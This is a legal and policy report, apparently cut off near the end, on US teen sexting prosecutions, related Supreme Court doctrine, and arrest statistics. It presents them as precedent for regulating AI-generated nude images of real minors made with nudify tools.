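# What Teen Sexting Prosecutions Show About Regulating Young Users of AI Image Tools

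## What are sexting and AI-made nudes, and what law covers images of minors?

Sexting is sending or receiving nude or sexual pictures by phone or online. Adults do it too, but this report covers sexting by people under 18. The defence lawyer Amy Kimpel, in *Using Laws Designed to Protect as a Weapon* (2010), cites a survey in which 20 per cent of American teenagers had sent or posted a nude or semi-nude picture of themselves, and 31 per cent had received one of somebody else. American law already classified a sexually explicit picture of a 16-year-old as child pornography. From the mid-2000s, some prosecutors used statutes written with adult abusers in mind to charge teenagers who had photographed themselves or passed on a classmate's picture.

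An AI-made nude is a fake nude or sexual picture that software makes from ordinary photographs of a real, identifiable person. Reports of boys making them of girls at their own schools began in mid-2023, and legislators, prosecutors, schools and technology companies are still working out how to respond. The sexting prosecutions are the closest precedent, though it is not obvious how well they fit.

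The statutes still use the term "child pornography", but the US Justice Department, victims' organisations and many states now prefer "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM), which they consider a more accurate description of what happens to the children (North Dakota Legislative Council, 2026). Neither term fits a picture that a 16-year-old took of herself for her boyfriend well.

### Four different acts

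Public discussion tends to treat four different acts as one. In the simplest, a minor takes a sexual picture of himself or herself, called a self-produced image, and keeps it or sends it to one person who wants to see it. Nobody else finds out unless the picture is shared further.

Non-consensual sharing begins when the recipient passes the picture on to a friend, a group chat or, after a break-up, a whole school. Hundreds of people may then see a picture that the person in it agreed to share with only one.

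Sometimes the sender did not freely agree. A boyfriend may nag a girl until she gives in, or a stranger may threaten to publish one picture unless she sends more (police call this sextortion). The resulting picture can look exactly like one sent willingly.

AI tools can make a nude image of someone who has never undressed for a camera or trusted anyone with a nude photo.

Almost anyone would consider these distinctions when assigning blame, but child pornography law mostly ignores them. Guilt depends on what the picture shows and how old the person in it is. Whether that person agreed, why the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is also a minor affect the prosecutor's decision to charge far more than the definition of the crime.

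Nudify tools brought AI-made nudes into schools. These are apps, websites or bots made solely to turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a Stanford policy brief that draws on 52 interviews, explains that they require no skill because their makers have done the technical work in advance. The user supplies a photograph and quickly gets back a realistic fake. By contrast, many mainstream AI companies have committed to keeping such material off their systems, and making a particular abusive image with general-purpose software still takes some know-how. Nudify tools also let one user target many people, and they do not consistently block photographs of minors. The brief notes that some users are children themselves.

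### Why free-speech protection does not apply

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops government from punishing most speech, and pictures count as speech. Obscenity is an old exception. Since *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, portrays sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court made child pornography a separate exception.

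Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookstore owner, sold an undercover police officer two sexual films of young boys. A jury acquitted him of promoting obscene material but convicted him under a companion provision that required no proof of obscenity. New York's highest court overturned the conviction on free-speech grounds, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision.

Justice Byron White's opinion relies above all on the harm that being used in such a film does to a child's physical, emotional and mental health. The film is a permanent record, and its circulation makes the injury worse. White quoted a legal scholar who wrote that the child "must go through life knowing that the recording is circulating". White also argued that because producers work in secret while sellers have to be findable, a state may punish sellers severely to "dry up the market". The *Miller* test was irrelevant because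 whether a film appeals to the average viewer's lust has no bearing on whether a child suffered when it was made.

The exception covers only visual depictions of sexual conduct by children below an age set by statute, and the defendant must have some knowledge of what he is handling. Depictions that involve neither a live performance nor a photograph of one remain protected unless they are obscene. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court also let states punish mere possession, again to destroy the market.

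Ferber sold films of other people's children, so his case is only a loose fit for teenage sexting. Xiyin Tang, in *The Perverse Logic of Teen Sexting Prosecutions (And How to Stop It)* (2013), argues that the comparison still holds because the pictures are as permanent as Ferber's films and far easier to circulate, and because a classroom in which everyone expects such pictures creates demand for more. Tang also doubts that consent makes much difference, given the pressure on girls to send pictures and the general rule that minors cannot legally consent. Tang concludes that there is no free-speech right to sext, but considers long prison terms for it unjust and proposes exempting teenagers who could lawfully have sex with each other. Dawn Nunziato, a legal scholar to whom Tang responds, argues that typical sexting shows no abuse or exploitation and that these prosecutions cannot survive constitutional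 scrutiny.

Kimpel places the cases on a scale, with the state's interest compelling where a minor has recorded his own crime against another child and much weaker where a girl has only photographed herself. That seems the better reading of *Ferber*. Tang's point about circulation applies strongly to a boy who forwards a picture, but its application to the girl who sent it to him depends on a leak that may never happen.

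### Pictures of no real child, and altered pictures of real ones

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor, even if no child was involved, mainly because of concern about computer graphics. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). *Ferber* had allowed the ban on real child pornography because of the injury to the child who took part. A purely virtual image, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the Court, "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The government argued that abusers might use such images to groom children or might be emboldened by them, but the Court found these links too indirect to justify a ban on speech. The law would also have covered serious films in which adult actors play teenagers, including some versions of *Romeo and Juliet*.

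Another provision of the 1996 act covered what people then called morphing, the alteration of an innocent picture of a real child so that the child appears to engage in sexual activity. Nobody in the case challenged that provision, and the Court did not rule on it. Kennedy remarked only that morphed images affect the interests of real children, which makes them "closer to the images in *Ferber*" than purely virtual ones. An AI-made nude of a classmate is a morphed picture in this sense, so its constitutional status depends on a question the Supreme Court left open in 2002.

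Lower courts have mostly upheld the ban. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the conviction of a man who had put real children's faces on pornographic photographs of adults. The court acknowledged that appeals courts disagree, but it joined the majority in holding that the First Amendment does not protect such pictures. According to a law review article, *No Child Was Harmed in the Making of This Video* (2021), the court based its decision on harm to the child's emotional health and reputation. This is the second harm described in *Ferber*, and the first was absent from this case. The judges did see the offence as less serious because no child had taken part in a sex act, so they refused to apply a sentencing increase for sadistic images.

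*Ashcroft* still applies where no real child appears. On 25 August 2026 another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, upheld the dismissal of a possession charge against a man who had used AI software to generate hyper-realistic abuse images, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). The child-protection group PACT, in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026), describes the ruling as limited to home possession of images "not depicting a particular child". It would not protect a boy who has a fake nude of a girl in his class.

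### The federal definition and the penalties

The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of Title 18, supplies the current terms. A minor is anyone under 18. Child pornography is a visual depiction of "sexually explicit conduct" in any of these cases:

- a real minor took part in the making of it;
- it is a computer image that an ordinary viewer could not tell from a picture of a real minor (Congress put this wording in place in 2003, after *Ashcroft*);
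- someone has created or altered it so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in the conduct.

The identifiable-minor clause is the one that fits AI-made nudes. The person shown must be recognisable as an actual person, for instance by her face, but the government does not have to prove who she is.

A nude image of a minor counts as child pornography under federal law only if it shows sexually explicit conduct, which means real or simulated sexual acts or a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. The Justice Department's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Child Pornography* (2023) advises that a picture of a naked child may be illegal if it is "sufficiently sexually suggestive", a standard that leaves much to the judgment of prosecutors and juries. A fake that shows a classmate standing unclothed is thus a less certain federal case than one that shows her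 in a sexual act. The guide also warns that the age of consent is irrelevant, so an explicit picture of two 17-year-olds having sex is illegal even in a state where the sex itself is lawful.

Section 2251 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title covers production, and section 2252A covers the other offences below. The prison terms are for an adult with no relevant earlier conviction.

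| Conduct | Federal prison term |
|---|---|
| Using, persuading or coercing a minor to engage in sexual conduct for a picture | 15 to 30 years |
| Distributing or receiving child pornography | 5 to 20 years |
| Possessing it | Up to 10 years; up to 20 if it shows a child who is under 12 or prepubescent |
| Distributing an altered picture of an identifiable minor, or making one in order to distribute it | Up to 15 years, no minimum |

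The production offence clearly covers someone who pressures a girl into posing. It fits a girl who photographs herself much less well, since she would have to be both the person who uses a minor and the minor. Distribution requires neither a sale nor a large audience. The Justice Department notes that using the internet almost always brings a case under federal jurisdiction, so a pupil who forwards one explicit picture of a classmate has, as the law is written, committed a crime that carries a five-year minimum sentence for adults.

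An altered picture of an identifiable minor also meets the general definition of child pornography. If an AI-made nude of an identifiable minor is explicit enough, a federal prosecutor can therefore charge either the ordinary distribution offence, which carries a minimum sentence, or the separate offence, which does not. A defendant can normally answer a distribution charge by proving that no actual minor was used in making the picture, but Congress withdrew that defence for altered pictures of identifiable minors. A person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else.

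Teenagers more often face the state versions of these laws, which can apply alongside the federal ones or in their place. State definitions vary, and according to Pfefferkorn, some states did not ban altered pictures of real children until the recent wave of legislation on AI images.

### Juvenile court and the decision to charge

Most American minors who break the law go to a juvenile court, a separate system whose stated aim is to correct young people more than to punish them. A judge usually decides the case alone, because the Constitution does not guarantee a jury in juvenile court, and many states close the hearings to the public. A finding that the minor committed the offence is called an adjudication of delinquency, the counterpart of a conviction. The judge can then order probation, counselling or a period in a juvenile facility.

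Some minors still end up in adult court. Kimpel found states where the age limits for juvenile court and child pornography law did not match. Under North Carolina law in 2008, juvenile court took only offenders under 16, while the pornography statute protected everyone under 18. A 16-year-old could therefore be tried as an adult under a statute that protected 16-year-olds as children.

Police investigate, and a prosecutor, usually an elected county official, chooses whether to drop the case, file it in juvenile court or, where state law allows, seek an adult trial. The prosecutor may also offer diversion, such as education, counselling, community service or restorative meetings, in place of formal prosecution. Prosecutors have this discretion for every crime, but it matters more than usual here. The statutes do little to distinguish the girl who sent a picture from the boy who spread it,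 so the prosecutor has to do so. Diversion can also depend heavily on the threat of prosecution. Kimpel describes a Pennsylvania prosecutor who offered students a course on pornography and sexual violence as an alternative to charges that carried imprisonment and registration, which seventeen students accepted and three sued over.

Sex offender registration requires a person to be listed with the authorities, in some cases publicly. It can follow a juvenile adjudication as well as a conviction, and Kimpel lists consequences for work, housing, later sentences and parental rights. Under the federal Adam Walsh Act of 2006, states risk losing a tenth of a federal justice grant unless they register juveniles who were at least 14 and whose offence was comparable to aggravated sexual abuse or worse. Sending a picture is much less serious than that, but states can require registration for lesser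 offences. In 2008, prosecutors charged a 15-year-old Ohio girl over nude phone pictures of herself, and she faced a possible twenty years on the register.

### England, Canada and Australia

Other common-law countries also set the age at 18 and have had the same difficulty with teenagers. England's offence is broader than the American one. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any "indecent" photograph, and since 1994 it has also covered "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs, whether or not a real child appears in them. English law therefore has no equivalent of the gap that *Ashcroft* opened in the United States. Since 2016, however, English police have been able to record a sexting offence and close the case if further action would not serve the public interest. In Canada, the protection for teenagers is part of the law itself. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001),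 the Supreme Court upheld the ban on possession but read a private-use exception into it. The exception protects writings and drawings that a person makes alone and keeps entirely private, and recordings of lawful sexual activity that the people in them keep strictly to themselves. The court gave the example of a teenage couple with pictures of each other, who lose the protection once either of them shows the pictures to someone else. In Australia, a federal prosecution of anyone who was under 18 at the time of an online child abuse material offence needs the Attorney-General's consent. In 2014 the state of Victoria exempted many consensual exchanges between minors close in age and created a separate offence of distributing intimate images.

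## How were teenagers prosecuted for sexting, and how often?

Child pornography statutes barely distinguish a teenager who photographs herself from an adult who exploits her, so American defence lawyers asked judges to make that distinction. Appeal courts in Florida, Washington, Colorado and Maryland declined. Federal judges in Pennsylvania stopped one prosecutor without ruling on the distinction, and a couple in North Carolina accepted lesser charges before any judge had to rule on it. Cases that reach the law reports or the national news tend to be unusual, so they are better evidence of what prosecutors could do to a teenager than of how often they did it. The best source on frequency is a national survey of police work in 2008 and 2009.

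### Couples who kept their pictures to themselves

On 25 March 2004, a 16-year-old Florida girl, identified in court papers as A.H., and her 17-year-old boyfriend took 117 digital photographs of themselves naked and engaged in sexual behaviour. She emailed them to him, and nobody else saw them. The state charged both as juveniles with producing, directing or promoting a picture of sexual conduct by a child, a second-degree felony. It also charged the boy with possession.

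A.H. relied on the Florida constitution, which expressly protects privacy. In *B.B. v. State* (1995), the Florida Supreme Court had relied on that right to rule that the state could not use a statute against unlawful intercourse to prosecute a minor for sex with another minor. A.H. also argued that she was younger than her supposed victim. The trial judge was willing to assume that her privacy was at stake but thought prosecution was the least intrusive way to protect children from exploitation, because it would let the state supervise and counsel her. She pleaded no contest, received probation and appealed.

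In *AH v. State*, Judge Wolf (2007) held for a two-to-one majority that A.H. could not reasonably have expected the pictures to stay private. Wolf reasoned that a photograph is a record that other people may see later, that the couple had shared the pictures with each other, and that teenage relationships tend to end. Wolf predicted that one of them would eventually pass the pictures on, to boast or for money, and noted that A.H. had told the police she was worried about what her boyfriend might do with them. Even if A.H. did have a right to privacy, Wolf held, the state had a compelling interest in preventing such pictures from ever existing. Hackers or a future employer might see them, and A.H. was "simply too young to make an intelligent decision".

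Judge Padovano argued in dissent that legislators had written the statute to protect children from abuse by others, and that the state was using it "to punish a child for her own mistake". If Florida could not prosecute a minor for having sex with another minor, he reasoned, it could not prosecute her for photographing it. He also noted that anything private can leak, as when a thief takes a purse with a photograph in it or a postman delivers a letter to the wrong house. The majority had also relied on a 1996 case about a boy who filmed himself with a younger girl and then played the tape to somebody else. The main reason that court gave for allowing the charge was that he had shown the tape, whereas A.H. had shown her pictures only to the person in them with her.

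Padovano's argument is stronger. Wolf may well be right about how teenage romances end, but that is a reason to punish whoever leaks the pictures, and A.H. was on probation even though no one had leaked them. The majority also, oddly, used her immaturity to support punishing her, when courts usually treat immaturity as a reason to blame a young defendant less. Kimpel points out that if the couple had been two years older, the same photographs would have been legal.

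In October 2014, sheriff's investigators in Fayetteville, North Carolina, searched a 16-year-old boy's phone with his mother's permission. They thought it might hold information about a suspected statutory rape, though he was neither a suspect nor a witness. The Christian Science Monitor's *When does teen sexting become child porn?* reported that they found an explicit picture of his girlfriend, who was also 16, and opened a second investigation. In February 2015 the boy faced five counts of sexual exploitation of a minor, four of them over photographs of himself. The girl faced two felony counts, both for photographing herself. Blythe's *Consensual 'sexting' between NC teens raises questions about criminal law* reported that the warrants listed her as both the "adult perpetrator" and the "minor victim".

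Both descriptions were legally accurate because North Carolina had not yet fixed the mismatch in its age limits. Only one other state still treated 16-year-olds as adults in criminal court. The age of consent was 16, so the couple could lawfully have sex, but the felony charges put them at risk of prison and lifetime sex offender registration.

No judge ruled on whether the charges were sound. In July the girl accepted a misdemeanour charge of disseminating harmful material to minors, with a year's probation, a $200 fine, a class on making better decisions and a ban on having a phone. In September the boy accepted two misdemeanour counts and a year's probation, and the state dropped the felonies, according to WTVD's *Fayetteville teen takes plea deal in sexting case* (2015). Both could have their records cleared if they completed the year. By then his school had kept him off its football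 team for about two weeks, which made the story national news.

Billy West, the district attorney, told reporters that the consequences of the original charges were "much too serious for the conduct". He also said, as Wolf did, that the only way to stop a picture spreading was for nobody to create it. West said his office usually reduced the charges in such cases and allowed a dismissal later, so the felony charge served mainly as a starting point for negotiation.

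### An ultimatum in Pennsylvania

The Pennsylvania prosecutor who offered students a course in place of charges used the same kind of leverage on a whole group at once. In October 2008, staff in the Tunkhannock school district confiscated several phones and found that boys had been trading pictures of semi-nude and nude girls, many of them pupils in the district. They handed the phones to the district attorney, George Skumanick. He told a school assembly that possessing such pictures could be a felony, and in February 2009 he wrote to the parents of 16 to 20 students.

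*Miller v. Skumanick* (2009), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, gives the families' account of what followed. Skumanick wrote to the students whose phones held the pictures and to the girls who appeared in them but not, the families alleged, to the people who had circulated them. Any student who refused or failed to complete his education programme would face charges. The programme was originally six to nine months long but was later cut to two hours a week for five weeks. It came with a $100 fee, six months' probation and drug tests. Girls and boys had separate groups. The girls had to write about what they had done and why it was wrong, and to learn "what it means to be a girl in today's society".

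At a courthouse meeting, one father asked how a picture of his daughter in a bathing suit could be child pornography. Skumanick replied that she had posed "provocatively". Another father asked who decided what that meant, and Skumanick reminded the group that he could charge all the students that night. Only one parent signed on the spot, but all except three families eventually agreed.

The three parents who refused had daughters in two photographs. One showed two girls of about 13 from the waist up in opaque bras, one talking on the phone and the other making a peace sign. The other showed a girl with a towel wrapped around her below her breasts, as if she had just come out of the shower. Skumanick argued that all three girls were accomplices in the production of child pornography because they had let somebody photograph them. He at first refused to give their lawyers copies, saying that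 he might commit a child pornography offence himself by doing so.

On 30 March 2009 Judge James Munley temporarily barred Skumanick from charging the girls. Munley thought the girls had a reasonable argument that the pictures did not show any sexual act the statute covered, and that there was no evidence they had distributed them. Skumanick lost an election that November. On appeal the county promised not to charge the two girls in bras but continued to defend its right to prosecute the girl in the towel.

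Writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Ambro (2010) ruled against the county in *Miller v. Mitchell*. Officials may not retaliate against a person for exercising a constitutional right, even by means that would otherwise be lawful. Ambro found two such rights at stake. The mother had the right to decide what her daughter learned about morality and being a girl, a responsibility that a district attorney, unlike a school, did not share. The girl had the right not to write an essay calling her conduct wrong when she did not believe it was. Skumanick had already announced that he would prosecute anyone who refused the programme, so a charge against her would be punishment for refusing.

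A retaliation claim of this kind fails if the prosecutor has probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. When the judges asked what grounds the county had, its lawyer said the picture was on her classmates' phones. Ambro answered that appearing in a photograph is not evidence of possessing or sending it. In April 2010 the county promised never to prosecute any of the three, and Munley made the ban permanent, according to *Miller v. Mitchell* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania).

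Ambro left open whether the statute could apply to the minor in the picture, so the ruling did not decide that teenagers may sext. He also accepted that ordinary diversion programmes may require people to admit wrongdoing, and that those who refuse may be prosecuted. If a girl had sent an explicit picture of herself, the county would have had the evidence it lacked here. The ruling came too late for the families who had signed. Ambro noted that the procedure they had agreed to gave them no opportunity to raise a legal challenge, so their children went on probation without any court considering whether the pictures were illegal.

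### The person in the picture as the offender

The state supreme courts that did take up the question Ambro avoided heard cases involving very different teenagers. In 2013 Eric Gray, a 17-year-old from Spokane County, Washington, sent an unsolicited picture of his genitals to a 22-year-old woman who used to work for his mother. He admitted that he had also been making harassing phone calls to her for a year. Gray had been diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome and was already on the sex offender register because of an earlier adjudication. Prosecutors charged him with telephone harassment and with dealing in depictions of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. A juvenile court found him guilty of the depictions charge, and the state agreed to dismiss the harassment charge. The court sentenced him to 30 days' confinement and 150 hours of community service, and again ordered him to register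 as a sex offender.

The choice of charge is strange. Gray was convicted under a statute that treats the minor in the picture as the victim, and he was that minor. A harassment conviction would have recorded the wrong he did to the woman.

S.K., the girl in the Maryland case, was 16 and shared a group chat with her two best friends, a girl of 16 and a boy of 17, in which they tried to outdo one another with silly pictures and videos. In October 2016 she sent them a one-minute video of herself in a sex act with a male whose age was never established. Two months later she and the boy fell out. He persuaded the other girl to go with him to the police officer at their school, and gave the officer the video. The other girl testified that he had bragged about S.K. going to jail and had spread the video around the school. He denied spreading it and said he had wanted S.K. to get help.

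When the officer interviewed S.K., she cried and gave him a written statement admitting that she was in the video and had sent it only to her two friends. He had read S.K. her rights but never told her that she was a suspect, and she thought he had come to stop the video from spreading. The state then charged her with filming a minor engaged in sexual conduct, distributing child pornography and displaying an obscene item to a minor. It had not charged either of her friends by the time of the hearing. The judge dismissed the filming count because there was no evidence that S.K. had held the camera, and found against her on the other two. The judge did not make her register as a sex offender, but she spent three weeks on electronic monitoring, followed by supervised probation with weekly drug tests and an anger management class.

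Maryland's highest court upheld both findings in August 2019. Mark Joseph Stern argued in *Maryland's Unjust Court Decision on Sexting* (2019) that the ruling encourages revenge porn against minors, who can no longer safely try to stop a picture from spreading. The facts support him, since S.K.'s attempt to get help led to the written admission. Similarly, the Florida court used A.H.'s worry about her boyfriend as part of its argument against her privacy claim.

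Colorado's supreme court had reached a similar result two months earlier in the case of a boy, T.B., who had swapped nude pictures with two girls during the 2012–13 school year. Police found the girls' pictures on his phone after arresting him over an unrelated sexual assault. The majority upheld his adjudication for sexual exploitation of a child, which required him to register as a sex offender (Getty, 2019, in the Maryland opinion *In re: S.K.*). By then, Colorado's legislature had made that kind of exchange a civil infraction with a fine of up to $50, but the change came too late to help T.B.

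### Why judges found no exception

The judges began with the wording of the statutes. In both Washington and Maryland, the offence is something "a person" does with a picture of "a minor". A person is any individual and a minor is an individual under 18, so the same individual can be both. Writing for the Washington Supreme Court in *State of Washington v. Eric D. Gray* (2017), Justice Owens added that the legislature had written an exemption into another section of the same chapter, which expressly protects minors who receive payment for sexual conduct from a charge of promoting commercial sexual abuse. Because the section at issue has no such protection, Owens inferred that the legislature did not intend any.

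The majorities thought the laws' purpose supported the same reading. Washington's legislators had declared an interest in eliminating child pornography "at all levels in the distribution chain", which begins with whoever makes the picture. Getty read Maryland's amendments since 1978 as steadily widening the law. S.K.'s lawyers argued that a minor is "engaged as a subject" in sexual conduct only when she cannot consent to it. Getty worried that this would create a loophole, because prosecutors with abuse images from abroad would have to prove that an unidentified child was below the age of consent in whatever country the picture came from. This is a good objection to S.K.'s definition of "subject", but not to a narrower exemption for people who send pictures of themselves, because that exemption would not help someone trafficking in foreign images.

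Owens and Getty both expressed unease about prosecuting teenagers who share pictures willingly, but both said that only the legislature could create an exception. The Washington judges refused to consider willing exchanges because Gray's recipient had not wanted his picture. Getty urged Maryland's legislators to act, after a bill they had considered that spring failed to pass. Prosecutors in the Maryland case argued that juvenile court can offer resources to minors who are engaging in "self-harm".

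Justice Gordon McCloud, writing for the three dissenters in Washington, relied on an old rule that legislators who pass a law to protect a class of people are presumed to exempt that class from punishment under it, unless they say otherwise. In *Gebardi v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a statute that punished "any person" who transported a woman across state lines for prostitution. Although the text did not exempt the woman herself, the Court held that the government could not convict her of conspiring in her own transportation, because Congress had evidently meant to leave her consent unpunished. In the dissenters' view, the rule covered Gray because Washington's statute protected children shown in sexual pictures, and Gray was such a child.

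Owens replied that *Gebardi* and the cases that followed it mostly concern accomplices and conspirators, whereas Gray had acted alone. She added that an exception for victims might still apply to children who take part in making pornography with others. Gordon McCloud had anticipated the argument about accomplices and conspirators. In *Gebardi*, she noted, the government had conceded that the woman could not be guilty of the main offence, and the dispute was over whether she could be charged with conspiracy instead. She reasoned that a rule protecting a victim from the conspiracy charge ought to protect her from the direct charge too. Gordon McCloud also listed results that she could not believe the legislature had wanted. An adult may send another adult a nude picture of himself without committing this felony, while a child who does so risks up to ten years. A 12-year-old whom an adult has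 groomed into sending pictures also commits the crime.

Judge Hotten, the lone dissenter in Maryland, based her argument on the structure of the statute, which lists five offences after the phrase "a person may not". One is causing or inducing a minor to take part in obscene material, and her dissent records the state's concession that the person and the minor in that offence must be two people. Because "person" appears once, before the whole list, she argued that it must have the same meaning for every offence. S.K. had stayed out of school for a month after the video spread, and Hotten called the prosecutors' failure to use their discretion to leave the case alone "highly problematic".

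For bans on distribution, the majorities have the more natural reading of the text, since someone who sends a picture of herself does distribute it. Their reading is weaker for production charges, where verbs like "cause" and "induce" seem to require a second person. Gordon McCloud would have applied her rule to Gray, whose real victim was the woman he had been harassing, but it fits the groomed 12-year-old much better. Yet she was right that the majority could not confine its ruling to people like Gray. If "person" includes the minor in the picture when he harasses a woman, it also includes a girl who sends her own picture to her boyfriend. The ACLU of Washington (2016) drew that conclusion in an update after the ruling, warning that any minor involved in sexting still risked a felony charge unless the legislature changed the law. It asked prosecutors to use their discretion in the meantime.

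### What police did with the cases they saw

Janis Wolak, David Finkelhor and Kimberly Mitchell of the University of New Hampshire had already tried to measure whether American police and prosecutors were using that discretion. For *How Often Are Teens Arrested for Sexting?* (2012), they mailed questionnaires to a stratified national sample of 2,712 law enforcement agencies, asking about cases from 2008 and 2009 that involved sexual images made by minors. They then telephoned investigators for the details of 675 cases. They included a case only if the investigator considered the picture child pornography under the applicable law. They estimated that American police had handled 3,477 such cases in the two years, with a margin of error of about 200.

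The researchers classed two-thirds of the cases as aggravated, meaning that an adult was involved or a minor had acted maliciously, abusively or without the other person's consent. For example, an adult might have solicited the picture, or a boy might have sent his ex-girlfriend's picture round the school. They called the remaining cases experimental. In these, teenagers sent pictures to a boyfriend or girlfriend, or to somebody whose attention they wanted, with no adult involved and no ill will.

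Wolak and her colleagues report the shares and arrest rates. Multiplying them by the estimated total gives the approximate numbers in the table.

| Type of case | Share of cases | Estimated cases, 2008–09 | Cases with an arrest | Estimated cases with an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult involved | 36% | 1,250 | 62% | 780 |
| Aggravated, minors only | 31% | 1,080 | 36% | 390 |
| Experimental | 33% | 1,150 | 18% | 210 |

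Police drew distinctions that the statutes did not. They were more than three times as likely to make an arrest when an adult was involved as when teenagers were only experimenting, and they arrested nobody in more than four out of five experimental cases. Sex offender registration followed in only a few unusual cases. Still, police made arrests in roughly a hundred experimental cases a year across the country, about a third of all the arrest cases that involved no adult. By definition, the teenagers in these experimental cases had done nothing malicious.

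The categories describe whole cases, so the person arrested was not necessarily the one who behaved worst. The Florida and Fayetteville couples would count as experimental. S.K.'s case would probably count as aggravated because somebody spread her video without her agreement, but she was the only teenager the state charged. The 36 per cent arrest rate in aggravated cases may therefore include arrests of victims. The figures also depend on investigators' accounts of cases that had sometimes been closed for a year or more, and investigators have some reason to describe an arrest as justified.

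Arrests are also a narrow measure of official action. The Tunkhannock students who accepted probation had not been charged, and officials did not need to arrest them to get their signatures. S.K.'s prosecutors began with an interview at school and then filed a petition in juvenile court, which investigators might or might not have described as an arrest.

*Sexting: When Are State Prosecutors Deciding to Prosecute?* (2013), by Wendy Walsh, Wolak and Finkelhor, surveyed state prosecutors and found that 62 per cent had handled a sexting case involving juveniles. Only 36 per cent had ever filed charges in one, mostly for child pornography offences. The respondents dealt with crimes against children that involved technology, so they would have seen more sexting cases than their colleagues. The findings fit West's account in Fayetteville, where his office had handled about a dozen cases in the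 past year and he knew of none that had ended in a felony conviction or sex offender registration. Prosecutors did use the felony charge, but most cases ended in something milder.

### A teenager's yearly chance of arrest

The police survey provides the arrest count needed to estimate how likely a teenager who made an explicit picture was to be arrested. Excluding cases that involved an adult, in which the adult was the likelier suspect, about 600 cases led to an arrest over two years, or about 300 a year.

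The denominator comes from a companion survey by the same research group. For *Prevalence and Characteristics of Youth Sexting*, Mitchell, Finkelhor, Lisa Jones and Wolak (2012) interviewed 1,560 internet users aged 10 to 17 by telephone. About 1 per cent had appeared in or made a sexually explicit picture in the past year, meaning one that showed naked breasts, genitals or buttocks. Including nearly nude pictures raised the share to 2.5 per cent. The survey that Kimpel cites found 20 per cent, but it covered teenagers up to 19 and asked whether they had ever sent or posted even a semi-nude picture. The 1 per cent figure is the right one here, because the police survey covered only pictures that investigators thought illegal.

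The United States had roughly 33 million people aged 10 to 17 at the time, and 1 per cent of them is 330,000. With 300 arrests a year, the chance of arrest in that group was about 0.09 per cent a year, or one in 1,100. For experimental cases alone, with about 100 arrests a year, it was closer to one in 3,200.

The calculation assumes one arrested minor per case. If police typically arrested two, the risk doubles to about one in 550. The 1 per cent figure is also uncertain because it represents only about sixteen of the young people interviewed. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 0.6 and 1.7 per cent, which would put the risk between one in 700 and one in 1,900. Some teenagers will also not have told a stranger who telephoned them at home about their pictures, which would make the real risk lower than calculated.

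A harder problem is that the arrests and the 330,000 do not cover quite the same people. Police could arrest a boy who had only received a picture or passed it on, and he would be counted among the arrests but not among the 330,000. In the companion survey, 5.9 per cent had received an explicit picture, which is nearly 2 million people. If they are included, the yearly risk falls to roughly one in 7,000. The two surveys also covered slightly different periods, because the interviews began in 2010. None of these adjustments brings the risk close to one in a hundred.

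In a given year, police handled about 1,100 sexting cases with no adult involved, or one for every 300 teenagers who had made an explicit picture. They arrested somebody in more than one in four of those cases. Teenagers who made these pictures were protected almost entirely by the fact that no school official, investigator or other authority ever found out.

Enforcement also varied a good deal from place to place. Cumberland County, where the Fayetteville couple lived, has about a thousandth of the American population, so at the 2008–09 national rate it would have had about one arrest of this kind every three years. West counted a dozen cases in a single year, not including those that went to juvenile court. Camera phones were far more common by 2015, and some of West's cases may not have begun with an arrest, but a gap that wide suggests that where a teenager lived mattered a great deal.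 According to Blythe, the county's investigators dealt with sexting allegations several times a month, mostly about pictures that someone had shared with a group without the teenager's consent. In Wyoming County, Pennsylvania, which has fewer than 30,000 people, Skumanick threatened at least 16 students with charges in one winter.

Later police figures from England and Wales are an order of magnitude higher. The National Police Chiefs' Council counted more than 6,000 sexting offences involving people under 18 in the year to March 2017, in a population with about a sixth as many teenagers as the United States. The spread of smartphones in the intervening eight years must explain part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from recording rules, because English forces have to record an offence when someone reports one, even if they then close the case. The American figure covers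 cases that investigators remembered and considered illegal. Neither total measures how many teenagers were sexting, and the English one gives little indication of how many of those on record ever faced a charge.

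## Did the threat of prosecution deter teenagers?

A teenager who made an explicit picture in 2008 or 2009 had roughly a one in 1,100 chance of arrest that year. A risk that small can still deter people if they think it is larger. Presumably Skumanick had this in mind when he told a school assembly in Tunkhannock that possessing such pictures could be a felony.

Deterrence theory holds that the threat of punishment prevents an act if the punishment is likely, severe and swift enough. It also assumes that people know the rule and think of it before they act. Decades of research on the theory have produced mixed results, as Patchin and Hinduja (2018) note in *Deterring Teen Bullying*. The two criminologists direct the Cyberbullying Research Center, which has surveyed American teenagers about sexting since 2010.

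### What teenagers knew and expected

Two American studies that asked young people about the law seem to conflict. *What Do Kids Think About Sexting?* (Gewirtz-Meydan, Mitchell and Rothman, 2018) analysed the same 1,560 telephone interviews with 10- to 17-year-olds that produced the 1 per cent figure for explicit pictures. Most of them considered sexting a crime. Only 14 per cent thought it was not or were unsure, according to *Older teens less likely to think sexting would get them in trouble*, from The Journalist's Resource.

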